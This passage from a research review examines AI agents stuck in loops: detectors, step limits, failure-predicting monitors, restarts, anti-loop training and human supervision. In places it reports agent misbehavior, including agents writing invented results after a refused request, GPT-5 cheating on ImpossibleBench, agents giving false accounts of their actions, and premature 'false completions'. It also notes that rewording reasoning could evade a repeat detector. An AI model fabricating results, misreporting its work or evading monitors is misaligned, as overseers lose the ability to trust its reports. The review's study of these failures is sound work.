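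IAL-Scan reported 74 suspected faults. The researchers inspected them by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects (about 0.7% of the projects they scanned). The most common types were unlimited retries after an error (17 cases), unlimited rounds of tool calls (16) and unlimited turns in conversations between agents (14).

In the LiteRAG project, the code prompts a model for a plan and repeats the request until it can parse the reply. It discards the parsing errors and sets no limit on retries, so if the model made the same formatting mistake every time, the loop would never end. In an assistant published by NVIDIA, the code responds to an empty reply by adding the line "Respond with a real output." to the context and calling the model again. These retries have no limit either, and each one makes the context longer.

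A limit can also be in the wrong place. If an outer program keeps restarting an agent, a cap on the agent's turns will end each run but won't limit the number of restarts.

A project with one of these faults could loop forever but may never have done so, since most of the cycles end if the model gives a suitable reply, so the 0.7% doesn't measure how often loops happen. The survey also leaves out repetition that can't be seen in the code, including most of the loops in the previous section.

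### Does the agent have anything better to try?

The simplest explanation for a loop is that the agent has no better action to propose. This would explain why loops are more common on hard tasks and why stopping them often doesn't help. Gumaan's ban on repeats made them less common but didn't change the number of tasks solved. In one run without the ban, the agent had to save a converted distance to a file and made the same faulty call at all five remaining steps. Under the ban, it made the call once, then added pieces of the error message to it as an extra argument, which also failed. About 18% of this model's actions were ordinary sentences where the harness needed a tool call, and changing the record of failures would not fix that.

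Stronger models seem better at recovering from mistakes. *SciAgentGym* (Shen, Yang et al., 2026) analyzed 6,617 errors that agents made with scientific tools. The median model adjusted its behavior after 32.9% of errors and corrected the faulty argument after only 6.6%. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the chance of a correct action right after a mistake fell from 29% to 10% as the run went on, and stayed low. Claude Sonnet 4's chance fell to 9% around steps 8 and 9 but recovered to 63% by steps 10 to 12.

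This fits the idea that weak models lack alternatives, but part of the difference may be a habit that training can change. Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on examples of scientific tool use. It solved 30.1% of tasks when the examples included errors followed by corrections, and 26.6% when they did not.

Other results don't fit the explanation at all, because the agents could produce a better action but did not choose it. Granite 4 Small could write the missing brace, since it succeeded in all its other runs. The lockbox agent solved many more puzzles when the software gave it worse information, which can't have taught it anything new about the puzzle.

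To tell whether a looping model lacked a good action or ranked one too low, researchers can return to the point where the loop began and have the model choose again many times, with some randomness. If a good action turns up often, the problem was the ranking. Pipis and colleagues did this for a contest problem on which OpenThinker3-1.5B had repeated one fact about the question until it reached its length limit. Its new attempts were far less likely to contain the ideas needed for a solution than attempts by its teacher, QwQ-32B, from the same point, so on that problem the small model mostly lacked a better step.

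An agent that can't solve its task can stop and tell someone, which is better than repeating a failed action. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents email accounts and computers of their own to control for two weeks, and judged that the agents could not reliably recognize when a task was beyond them. The same agents readily asked their owners for detailed instructions, so the problem was not a general reluctance to involve people.

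Woo and colleagues tested a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service that refused it access. Across six tasks, the agent using Qwen3-8B sent an average of 7.7 requests and reported the refusal in 67% of runs. With Qwen3-32B, it sent an average of 3.8 requests and reported the refusal in 50% of runs. In a third to a half of the runs, the agent wrote a file of invented results. When the software added a note that retrying could not work and that the agent should tell the user, the agent made one request and reported the problem in all 12 runs.

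## Can software detect a stuck agent and get it moving again?

Software can easily detect an agent that keeps making the same tool call, but detecting the loop seldom gets the task solved. The harness then has to intervene, and it can end the run, refuse the repeated call, or restart from a clean copy of the project. Developers can also train the model to loop less. These measures often save money, but they raise the success rate only if the agent was capable of solving the task, and current monitors are poor at judging that.

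### Limits on steps and cost

Limits on steps, time or money stop slow agents as well as stuck ones, but failed runs tend to be longer. In *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart*, Wang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of step limits on runs of the model Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. A limit that stopped about 5% of the runs that would have succeeded also stopped 19.8% of those that would have failed, and it saved 11.4% of all tokens. A stricter limit stopped 50.9% of the failures but also about 25% of the successes.

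The right limit on calls per run depends on the model. Jain and Vedam gave two models the same seven bug reports and allowed up to 30 calls per run. All 29 of GPT-5.6 Luna's successful runs finished within 16 calls, while DeepSeek V4 Flash's 24 successful runs took between 11 and 30. A limit of 16 calls would have stopped most of DeepSeek's successful runs but none of Luna's.

Raising the call limit doesn't necessarily help either. On four reports that Luna had failed five times each, the researchers allowed 60 calls instead of 30. One of 20 runs succeeded, at call 17, which was within the original limit. Another 17 runs ended after three badly formatted replies in a row.

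### Detecting and blocking repeated calls

A duplicate detector compares each action with earlier ones. OpenHands' *Agent Stuck Detector* documentation lists five patterns that its harness treats as signs of a stuck agent:

- The same action brings back the same observation four times.
- The same action leads to an error three times.
- The agent sends three messages in a row without user input or progress.
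- Two pairs of action and observation alternate for six cycles.
- Errors about the size of the context keep recurring.

The detector is on by default and can halt the run. Because it waits for several repeats, it raises fewer false alarms than the *DeLoop* definition, which counts a single repeat as a loop. But an agent waiting for a server to restart could still trigger it. It can also miss real loops, because it treats two actions as the same only if the agent's written thoughts match too. An agent that rewords its reasoning before each identical command could therefore escape detection.

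OpenRouter's *Doom Loop Detection* describes a detector with a different rule. It counts repeated inputs to a tool and doesn't reset the count when the agent uses other tools in between. If tests have their own tool, this rule would flag useful repeats, such as the date-parser agent's test runs, unless a developer exempts that tool. Unless the developer specifies which inputs matter, the detector also misses loops in which the inputs keep changing, such as when the model adds a new timestamp to each call.

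OpenRouter lets developers choose what happens as the number of repeated calls grows. The software can block the call, stop the run, or have a stronger model take one turn before the cheaper model resumes. Blocking alone is risky because a model can keep retrying the blocked call until it reaches some other limit.

In *DeLoop*, Chen and colleagues compared several responses to a loop, using Qwen3-8B on CodeGym with compaction. In their version of Reflexion, the model criticized its own work whenever a detector flagged it as stuck. The last row shows their own method, which trains the model before the run.

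| Response | Loop rate | Success | Steps per task | Tokens per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57.3% | 25.1% | 15.0 | 23,900 |
| Block repeated calls | 46.7% | 25.3% | 14.7 | 24,900 |
| End the run | 57.3% | 21.7% | 13.1 | 21,600 |
| Remind the model that it is stuck | 58.7% | 23.7% | 14.9 | 23,200 |
| Reflexion | 55.3% | 24.3% | 14.6 | 24,100 |
| Choose words with more randomness throughout | 63.3% | 29.3% | 17.0 | 18,500 |
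| Train the model against loops | 6.1% | 25.9% | 4.7 | 12,700 |

The blocker's loop rate includes the calls it refused. If we count only the calls that ran, the rate was 5.7%, but the agent's behavior hardly changed. In 71.3% of tasks, the agent proposed a call it had already made, compared with 69.8% without the blocker. The model still had to write out every refused call, so blocking saved no tokens.

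Ending stuck runs saved about 10% of the tokens but stopped some that would have recovered. Token use per solved task therefore rose slightly, from about 95,000 to 100,000. Reminders and Reflexion did not help. Runs with added randomness had more loops but also more successes. Each response was tested in only one run on 300 tasks, so differences of three or four percentage points in success rate could be due to chance.

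### Monitors that predict failure

A learned monitor can respond to signs of trouble other than exact repetition. *AgentStop* (2026) uses the probabilities of the model's least likely words, the amount of text the model writes at each step, and the overlap in text between consecutive steps. Most commercial services don't reveal the word probabilities it needs.

Wang and colleagues built FailFast, a monitor that needs only the text of the run. It is a small language model, with 0.6 billion parameters, that reads the bug report and the agent's last eight steps. The researchers trained it on runs labeled by whether they eventually succeeded. They also replayed each run's commands to count how many target tests the code passed at each point, which gave the monitor a measure of partial progress. FailFast raises no alarms during the first 20 steps, when the evidence is weakest.

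The table compares FailFast with a version of AgentStop that checks at every step and with a rule that uses only the number of steps. Each cell gives the share of failing Qwen3.6-27B runs the method caught, then the share of all tokens it saved.

| Successful runs wrongly stopped | FailFast | AgentStop | Step count |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 5% | 30.5% caught, 20.4% saved | 21.0% caught, 12.5% saved | 19.8% caught, 11.4% saved |
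| About 25% | 68.3% caught, 49.0% saved | 54.5% caught, 37.2% saved | 50.9% caught, 33.7% saved |

FailFast also worked on three other models without retraining. A version with 4 billion parameters was no better. Stopping runs early can lower the success rate, because some of those runs would have succeeded. The model solved 66.6% of the tasks without a monitor. Stopping 5% of its successful runs would lower that by about 3 percentage points, and stopping 25% would lower it by about 16, unless a second attempt solves those tasks.

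Some monitors use the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. *Doomed from the Start* (2026) reports that activations can predict failure from the first round of interaction. In the best cases, stopping likely failures early reduced generated text by 60.2% in TextCraft and 54.9% in WebShop, two simulated environments, while letting 90% of the runs that would succeed continue. This method works only with models whose internals developers can access.

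### Failing runs or hard tasks?

Much of this apparent skill may come from recognizing hard tasks rather than noticing that a run has gone wrong. The usual score for a monitor is the AUROC, the probability that the monitor rates a randomly chosen failed run as riskier than a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1.

*Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two bug reports that an agent attempted ten times each. The agent solved one nine times and the other once. A predictor that gives every run the failure rate of its task, without looking at the run, scores 0.90 across the 20 runs. It scores 0.5 when only runs of the same task are compared, because it gives them all the same rating.

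In the datasets studied, more than 99.9% of the comparisons behind the usual score were between different tasks or models. On comparisons limited to runs of the same task by the same model, early monitors scored 0.50–0.55. Monitors did better later in a run but worse with stronger agents. Across 17 models, the score was 0.83 for the weakest model and below 0.5 for the two strongest. Failure seems harder to predict from an agent's early steps when the agent is more capable.

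The researchers then simulated a queue of tasks with a fixed supply of tokens. A monitor needed a same-task score of about 0.84 to increase the number of tasks solved with 10 million tokens, and about 0.93 with 5 million. Information about difficulty helped instead with choosing which tasks to attempt. In one simulation with 2 million tokens, an agent that took tasks in turn solved 53 of 500. It solved 162 when the software used another model's results to favor tasks that seemed likely to succeed and likely to use few tokens.

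*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (Shi and Assunção, 2026) explains why the distinction between a hard task and a bad run matters for retries. If an agent solves easy tasks 90% of the time and hard ones 10% of the time, then in 50 runs on each it will fail about 5 times on the easy tasks and 45 times on the hard ones. A monitor that recognizes only hard tasks flags the 45 failures on hard tasks, where a retry succeeds 10% of the time, and misses the 5 on easy tasks, where a retry would succeed 90% of the time.

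Real monitors behaved similarly in their data. A score based only on how many other models failed to resolve a bug report reached 0.92, while monitors that read the agent's steps reached about 0.62. Adding the monitors' ratings to existing information about the task and the model brought no measurable improvement. These monitors were mostly simpler than FailFast, and they did not see the bug report.

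FailFast's training did include pairs of successful and failed runs on the same task, so it may pick up more about the run itself. But it can catch most of the failures it detects without seeing the agent's recent steps. Wang and colleagues tested a version that could not see those steps, and it still caught 44.9% of failures at a 15% false-alarm rate, compared with 58.1% for the full monitor.

### Does the old context spoil the next attempt?

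If an agent has failed, the harness can let it try again in the same conversation or clear the record first. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models the harm that an old record might do. A task takes T tool calls, all of which must succeed. Each call fails with probability ε₀ on the first attempt and with a higher probability ε₁ on later attempts, because the failed work is still in the context. The chances of success are then

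first attempt: p₀ = (1 − ε₀)^T

each later attempt: p₁ = (1 − ε₁)^T

and the probability of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p₀)(1 − p₁)^(K−1)

Yang applies this model to a coding agent called Verdent, which solved 76.1% of SWE-bench Verified on the first attempt and 81.2% within three consecutive attempts. If the attempts were independent and every task equally hard, three attempts would solve 1 − 0.239³, or 98.6%. To match the observed 81.2%, the chance that a retry succeeds after a failure (p₁) has to be only 11.3%. Under the model, if a task takes eight calls, keeping the record of failed attempts makes an error about seven times as likely at each call.

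Yang chose p₁ to produce the close match, so the match is not evidence for the model. Differences in task difficulty can explain the same numbers. Suppose the agent always solves 69.3% of the tasks, solves another 13.6% half the time, and never solves the remaining 17.1%. Independent attempts would then solve 76.1% on the first try and 81.2% within three, without any harm from the old record.

In Yang's comparison, another agent, USEagent, started each attempt fresh, so no record of earlier attempts could interfere. It solved 33.2% of tasks with one attempt and 49.5% with five, compared with the 86.7% expected if the attempts were independent. Yang attributes that gap to task difficulty, which probably explains part of Verdent's gap too.

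The advice to clear the context before retrying is less certain than the model implies, because deleting a failed attempt can restore the context that led to it, as Gumaan's experiments showed. Jain and Vedam tested a different kind of reset. After three badly formatted replies in a row, the harness discarded the conversation but kept the edited files, and gave the agent the original bug report with a short summary of which files had changed. Formatting errors ended 90% of the runs without the reset and none of the runs with it. But none of the 20 runs with the reset solved its task, compared with one of 20 without it, and the average cost rose by 57%. The wrong edits still in the files may have held the agent back, or it may have been unable to do the tasks at all.

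### Restarting with the old edits on offer

RestartSmart, the second part of Wang and colleagues' system, discards the conversation but saves the agent's edits. When FailFast raises an alarm, the harness waits until the agent has made another edit and then gone five steps without editing, so that it doesn't save half-finished work. It then restores the original project and starts the same model with an empty context and a new budget. The new agent gets a tool for inspecting, applying or removing the old edits. They are not applied at the start, and the prompt describes them as an unverified lead from a stopped attempt.

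The table shows results with FailFast set to stop about 25% of successful runs. A fresh restart here has no access to the old edits.

| Model | Success without monitor | Success with fresh restart | Success with old edits on offer | Extra tokens, fresh restart | Extra tokens, old edits on offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 48.2% | 49.8% | 52.0% | 12.1% | 39.2% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.6% | 66.8% | 71.8% | 18.2% | 43.8% |
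| Gemma4-31B | 62.2% | 63.6% | 65.2% | 9.8% | 36.9% |

The edits helped most by limiting the damage from false alarms. When FailFast wrongly stopped a Qwen3.6-27B run that would have succeeded, a fresh restart failed 27.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for a restart with the old edits. For runs that would have failed, the old edits raised the restart's success rate from 20.2% to 28.9%.

In SWE-Residual, by contrast, inherited work made agents much less successful. One likely reason is that those agents weren't warned that the work was faulty, whereas RestartSmart labels the edits as unverified and withholds them until the agent requests them. The tasks and models also differ, so the comparison is only suggestive.

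Giving the agent advice mid-run is a riskier alternative. Wang and colleagues had a stronger model watch the agent and point out its mistakes. This raised success by 4.2 points for Qwen3.5-9B but lowered it by 3.2 points for Qwen3.6-27B, perhaps because the advice disrupted sound work. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, estimating that stepping in mid-run would gain at most 4 to 8 points, even with perfect failure prediction.

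### When is a restart worth it?

Jain and Vedam argue that a monitor's accuracy can't show whether restarting will help. Let q be the probability that the current run would succeed if it continued, and R the probability that a fresh attempt would succeed with the budget that remains. Suppose the monitor flags a share f of the runs that would fail and a share s of those that would succeed, and the harness restarts every flagged run. The change in the success rate is

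(1 − q) f R − q s (1 − R)

The first term counts failures that the restart turns into successes. The second counts runs that would have succeeded without the restart but fail after it. The formula assumes that the new attempt is independent of the old one and that monitoring uses none of the budget.

Now suppose that half of the runs would succeed (q = 0.5), and that the monitor flags 90% of failures and 10% of successes. The formula becomes 0.45R − 0.05(1 − R), or

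0.5R − 0.05

| Chance that a fresh attempt succeeds (R) | Change in success rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | −5 points |
| 10% | 0 |
| 50% | +20 points |
| 80% | +35 points |

The monitor is 90% accurate in every row. In 100 runs, it stops 45 that would fail and 5 that would succeed, and leaves 45 successes untouched. If R is 0.8, the 50 fresh attempts produce 40 more successes, for a total of 85 instead of the 50 expected without the monitor. If R is zero, they produce none, and the five false alarms reduce the total to 45. R can be zero even when half of the current runs would succeed, for example because too little budget remains to start again.

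The formula also implies that a restart helps only if R is greater than the share of alarms that are false, which is 5 out of 50 in this example. Wang and colleagues' results fit this rule well. At the 25% setting, about 41% of FailFast's alarms for Qwen3.6-27B were false, and by their figures a fresh restart succeeded after about 42% of alarms, so it gained almost nothing. With the old edits available, the restart succeeded after about 55% of alarms, which accounts for the gain of 5.2 points.

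Jain and Vedam found no reliable gain from restarting in their own experiments. Restarting Luna after 16 calls had shown a small benefit, but it came from a single failed run and disappeared when they added 12 more bug reports. Over all 19 reports, restarting changed the success rate by −0.2 points, with a 95% interval from −4.2 to +2.5. On seven of the added reports, every run succeeded within 15 calls, so none reached the cutoff. On the other five, which were harder, only one of 25 runs succeeded, at call 23, after the cutoff.

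They also compared continuing with restarting for 103 combinations of task, model and step. None gave a statistically clear answer, partly because each model had made only five attempts per task. The experiments used a fixed cutoff instead of a learned monitor and covered a single software project, so they don't contradict the gains from RestartSmart. But their results match its finding that a fresh restart alone achieves little.

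Reusing failed work did not help on the hardest of these reports either. Jain and Vedam merged pairs of failed edits into 19 new versions of the code, and none passed the tests. They also gave four fresh agents all the failed edits for a task, labeled as failures, and no agent succeeded. RestartSmart was tested on a broader set of tasks, most of which the agent could already solve.

### Training the agent to leave a loop

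Detectors and restarts leave the model's habits as they were. DeLoop, the training method that gives Chen and colleagues' paper its name, tries to change them, using the agent's own runs as examples:

1. The agent works on training tasks with compaction, and the harness records every call and observation.
2. A program finds each looping action by the study's exact-match rule.
3. For each one, the program looks for the first later action in the same run that is neither a loop nor the same call. If there is none, it discards the example.
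4. It saves the context from just before the looping action, with the looping action as the rejected choice and the later action as the preferred one.
5. The researchers train the model on these pairs to favor the preferred choice.

In the server-grid example, the rejected action is the repeated search, and the preferred action is marking the server as visited. The method doesn't require knowing whether the agent solved the task, and 82.6% of the pairs for Qwen3-8B came from failed runs.

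The training step is direct preference optimization, a standard method for learning from pairs. Let x be the context, y⁺ the preferred action and y⁻ the rejected one. If π is the model in training and π₀ is the original, training minimizes

−log σ( β log[π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x)] − β log[π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x)] )

where σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the method holds the model to its original behavior. The loss falls when the preferred action gains probability relative to the rejected one.

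| Model | Loop rate before | Loop rate after | Success before | Success after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.3% | 6.1% | 25.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 42.9% | 12.3% | 45.1% | 52.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 38.5% | 12.9% | 37.7% | 44.8% |

For the two larger models, the gain from training mostly makes up for the harm done by compaction. With neither compaction nor training, Qwen3-14B succeeded in 54.0% of tasks and Qwen3-32B in 46.7%. In a separate comparison where Qwen3-32B had its full record, training raised its success rate from 46.3% to 51.3%, so training does more than repair bad summaries.

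Both the preferred and the rejected action in each pair matter. When Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B only to imitate the preferred actions, it still looped in 37.7% of runs. When they kept the rejected actions but replaced the preferred ones with random actions from the same record, it looped in 41.9%.

The trained model seems to have learned to avoid repeating a call more than to find the right next step. At 250 points where the original agent had looped, the trained model repeated the call 6.0% of the time, down from 15.6%. It took the preferred action about as often as before (19.2%, compared with 20.8%), but it ended the task by submitting an answer 24.0% of the time, up from 3.6%.

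This raises the worry that training had replaced loops with false completions. Chen and colleagues looked at 164 tasks on which the trained agent answered within four steps on average. It succeeded in 30.1% of these runs, the same rate as the original agent, but took 2.7 steps instead of 13.0, so the extra steps had been wasted. About 70% of these runs still failed, though, and a person watching would have had less warning that a run was failing.

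### Tasks beyond the agent

On a task that an agent can't solve, q and R are both zero, so the formula gives no gain from restarting, even with a perfect monitor, though stopping early can still save money. Such tasks may account for a large share of failures. In Shi and Assunção's data, seven models failed 994 runs on SWE-bench Verified, 448 of them on 64 bug reports that none of the seven solved. Each model tried each report only once, so some of the 64 may be solvable, but based on these results, switching between the seven models would not have rescued any of the 448 runs.

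The harness starts without a value for R, but it can improve its estimate after each failure. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of success on each fresh attempt at half of its tasks, and can never solve the other half. Its first attempt at a task has a 25% chance of success. After one failure, the next attempt has a 17% chance, and after three failures the chance is below 6%. A retry rule therefore also needs to specify when to give up, so that the harness can try a stronger model or hand the task to a person.

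Training a model to avoid loops can make it loop less without making it succeed more often. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to avoid loops, using examples from several environments. On ScienceWorld, its loop rate fell from 96.5% to 83.5%, but its success rate also fell, from 3.5% to 1.5%. On AppWorld, its loop rate fell from 73.7% to 40.9% and its success rate from 7.0% to 5.8%.

Software can use the agent's own judgment to help decide when to end a run. In *BAGEN* (2026), the harness prompted the model at each turn to assess whether it could still finish the task, and ended the run if the answer was no. This cut the tokens spent on failed runs by 28–64% but lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 points. GPT-5.2 saved the most tokens and also had the highest rate of wrongly abandoned runs, at 6.6%.

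## How do people supervise agents, and do they catch one that is stuck?

People do catch stuck agents, but the evidence doesn't show how many they miss, because it covers only the cases that someone noticed. In a study of Claude Code, about one interrupt in six came from a user who found the agent slow, hanging or excessive. In a later survey, 11 of 17 experienced users said that an agent had kept running without making progress. As people gain experience, they tend to stop approving each action and step in only when something looks wrong. They can then miss a stuck agent, because it often looks like a busy one.

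### Four forms of supervision

A person can approve each action before the harness runs it, watch the agent and interrupt it, answer the agent's questions, or review the result once it stops. Suppose the date-parser agent is in a loop, rerunning the same tests on an unchanged file.

| Form of supervision | What the person sees | Does it end the loop? |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A harmless request to run the tests | Only if the person notices having approved the same thing before |
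| Watching and interrupting | The same test failures again | Yes, if the person is looking and compares the results |
| Answering questions | Nothing, unless the agent asks | Only if the agent recognizes that it needs help |
| Reviewing the result | Nothing until the run ends | No, though a review can catch a false completion |

Developers mix these forms. Park, Arvi and colleagues (2026), in *The Work Behind Delegation*, watched 19 experienced developers use agents on their own projects for about 40 minutes, then asked them to draw diagrams of how they supervise. The study identified seven stages: planning, monitoring, waiting, reviewing, teaching the agent, fixing code by hand, and updating reusable guidance. It started from an older framework that Sheridan had developed for systems such as autopilots and industrial robots. That framework had no stage for waiting. A waiting developer may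 not be watching, so a loop that starts then can continue until the developer looks again.

Some developers pass part of the supervision to other agents, and some products do this by default. In Cursor's Auto-review mode, a classifier checks the agent's actions. When it blocks one, the agent receives the reason so that it can try something safer. About 7% of chats in this mode involve at least one interruption to the user. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, but that figure isn't comparable because it counts actions rather than chats. A classifier like this would probably let most loops through, because it checks for risky actions and rerunning a test isn't risky.

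### What Claude Code users do

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions from Claude Code and from customers who run Claude in their own software. In the paper, a "turn" is everything an agent does between starting work and stopping, which may include many tool calls. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

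Claude Code requires users to approve each action unless they change the settings. Users with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% among users with around 10 sessions.

Anthropic sorted 500,000 interrupts and 500,000 completed turns by their apparent reasons. The most common were:

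| Why users interrupted the agent | Share | Why the agent stopped itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To supply missing technical context or corrections | 32% | To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| The agent was slow, hanging or excessive | 17% | To gather diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| They had enough help to continue alone | 7% | To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
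| They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% | To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To change the requirements | 5% | To get approval before acting | 11% |

If the 17% share also holds for experienced users, they interrupt about 1.5% of their turns because the agent seems slow, hanging or excessive. The rate at which agents get stuck could be higher or lower, because this figure includes slow agents that would have finished and leaves out stuck agents that nobody interrupted.

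Anthropic interprets the rise in interrupts as a sign that experienced users are actively monitoring, which is plausible, but there are other explanations. Experienced users may set harder tasks, as the company acknowledges. If their turns also last longer, they have more time to interrupt each one. Users who reach 750 sessions also chose to keep using the product, so they may have supervised differently from the start.

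The data come from a single company, cover late 2025 and early 2026, and mostly concern software. Claude itself classified the sessions, and privacy rules prevented the researchers from checking its work against the underlying records. They did check some classifications against internal data, and found that Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. In customers' own software, people appeared to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks and 67% on complex ones, but because of these errors both figures are probably too high.

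### What users say goes wrong

For *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities between January 2025 and June 2026. A language model searched the posts for cases where an agent had handled a task in a way its user did not expect, and found 6,623 such failures in 4,367 posts. The researchers sorted the failures into 23 kinds, the most common of which was continuing to run without making progress.

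| Reported failure | Share of all reported failures |
|---|---|
| Running on without making progress | 15.4% |
| Ignoring an explicit instruction | 13.0% |
| Departing from the expected or agreed plan | 11.5% |
| Giving a false account of its actions | 10.3% |
| Using far more resources than the task needed | 9.1% |
| Stopping before the task was done | 4.5% |

One user of Cursor described an agent that apologized 64 times and tried to stop itself 294 times.

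These shares describe only the experiences people post about. The count also leaves out cases where an agent simply couldn't solve the problem. When checked against human labels, the classifier found only 66% of the failures present, though 95% of those it reported were real.

Mittal and colleagues therefore also surveyed 73 people who often delegate work to agents. Each participant read about five of the 23 kinds of failure, with an example of each, and said whether it had happened to them. Of the 17 asked about agents that keep running without making progress, 11 had experienced it. With so few people, the true share among similar users could be anywhere from about 41% to 83%. How often a failure appeared on Reddit had almost no correlation (0.03) with how many participants had experienced it.

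Participants' memory was an even worse guide. Before they saw the examples, only 36 of the 73 participants could describe a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Thirteen of 16 people said an agent had been excessively flattering or apologetic, but nobody had mentioned this unprompted. Asking developers in interviews what goes wrong with their agents will therefore miss many failures.

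Participants expected more serious failures to be harder to notice, with a correlation of −0.61 between seriousness and noticeability across the 23 kinds of failure. But the survey measured opinions and did not test whether anyone noticed a failure. People who had experienced a failure thought it was easier to notice than people who had only imagined it, perhaps only because nobody can report a failure they overlooked.

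For the longer term, participants most often proposed better instructions (36% of their remedies). This is a weak remedy for loops, since reminding a model that it was stuck did not reduce looping in the *DeLoop* experiments. One participant had a more promising routine of setting explicit limits on time and iterations and stopping the agent if it repeated work without meaningful progress.

### How much work still needs a person

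OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), as reported in The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), estimates how often the company's agents finish research tasks without help. In October 2026, agents completed 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so part of the improvement may come from researchers learning which tasks to delegate.

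Success rates also varied widely by kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

A task that an agent can't finish alone may still succeed with human help. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* covers an earlier OpenAI report, with data from January to July, in which more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks needed at least one human intervention. A measure that counted only unaided successes would have missed those tasks.

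In October 2026, Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* that about 88% of Google DeepMind's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. This measures something different from OpenAI's success rate, so it is not necessarily as unfavorable to agents as it sounds. A developer who corrects one detail in an hour of an agent's work has steered that change, even if the agent did nearly all of it.

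People also have to judge the work that agents finish. In *Optimizing a 200,000-line Python codebase overnight with Gemini 4 Argon*, three Google employees, Weale, Yang and Biernat (2026), describe letting an agent run for 11 hours on a software library with nearly 17,000 tests. They adopted two of its optimizations and rejected four others in review. The two they adopted cut the time to prepare long sessions by about 40% and made the library load 21% faster. Google published the example to promote its new model, so the run probably isn't typical, but even here the reviewers rejected more optimizations than they accepted.

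Results can still need review after publication. The Rundown AI notes that OpenAI released a collection of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, and that the next day OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised 14 more.

### Does stepping in help?

The OpenAI data show that people often intervene in tasks that succeed, but not that the interventions caused the success. Comparing runs with and without help could make useful help look harmful, because people step in mostly when a run is going badly. Suppose half of an agent's runs go smoothly and succeed 90% of the time without help. The other half would succeed 20% of the time alone and 50% with help, and a person helps with all of them. The helped runs would succeed less often than the unhelped runs (50% against 90%), even though help raised the overall success rate from 55% to 70%.

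The same problem affects comparisons over time. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. Interventions may have been as useful as before, with better models needing fewer of them.

Few benchmarks have been designed to measure how people supervise agents or whether they notice when one is stuck. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) pointed out that benchmarks tested either chatbots answering questions or agents working with no supervision, while most real use falls somewhere between. It argued that human feedback might greatly increase accuracy, so tests without people could underestimate how useful agents are. Tests with people are expensive and hard to run, however. A fair one would give agents the same tasks with and without a person available,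 and decide at random which runs get help.

Some experiments described earlier partly address this question. In *ImpossibleBench*, GPT-5 cheated much less when it had the option to stop and flag the task for a person, even before anyone had answered. When Wang and colleagues had a stronger model advise a coding agent during its runs, success rose for one model and fell for another. People may give better advice than a model, but their advice can also disrupt work that was going well.

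Help should matter most when the person knows something the agent can't find out, such as whether "03/04/2026" means 3 April or 4 March. An agent that guesses will be right about half the time, and if a task contains three independent choices like this, it will get all three right only 12.5% of the time. Retrying doesn't help because no visible test distinguishes right from wrong, but the user could settle all three choices with short answers. A missing password is an even clearer case, since the agent can't succeed without it however often it tries.

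In Claude Code, 32% of user interruptions were to supply missing context or corrections. When the agent stopped itself, the reason was a vague request or missing access 25% of the time. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it asked more often than users interrupted it. Anthropic cautions that Claude may still ask unnecessary questions or stop at the wrong moments.

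Answering an agent's question helps less if the agent already has all the information but can't do the work. The person then has to do the difficult part, give the task to a stronger model or cancel it.

### Why people miss a stuck agent

The simplest reason is that there is too much to watch. In October, OpenAI researchers each ran agents for an average of about 46 hours a day, the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays. For more than two-thirds of the researchers, the daily peak averaged at least four agents running at once. Someone who did nothing but watch agents for eight hours could give each hour of agent work about ten minutes of attention. Most people will instead check from time to time. If someone checks an agent every 40 minutes and it gets stuck at a random moment, it will run for another 20 minutes on average before the next check, and longer if that check doesn't reveal the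 problem.

What a supervisor sees may well not reveal that an agent is stuck. Gemini 3 Pro's loop between two Wikipedia pages was visible only in the sequence of clicks, and Kimi-K2's debugging of its own scripts would look like diligent work to anyone who watched for a few minutes. Mittal and colleagues argue that a chronological log is a poor tool for supervision because users have to work out how each action relates to the task. An agent's summary is shorter, but 10.3% of reported failures involved an agent giving a false account of its actions, which suggests that summaries can be wrong.

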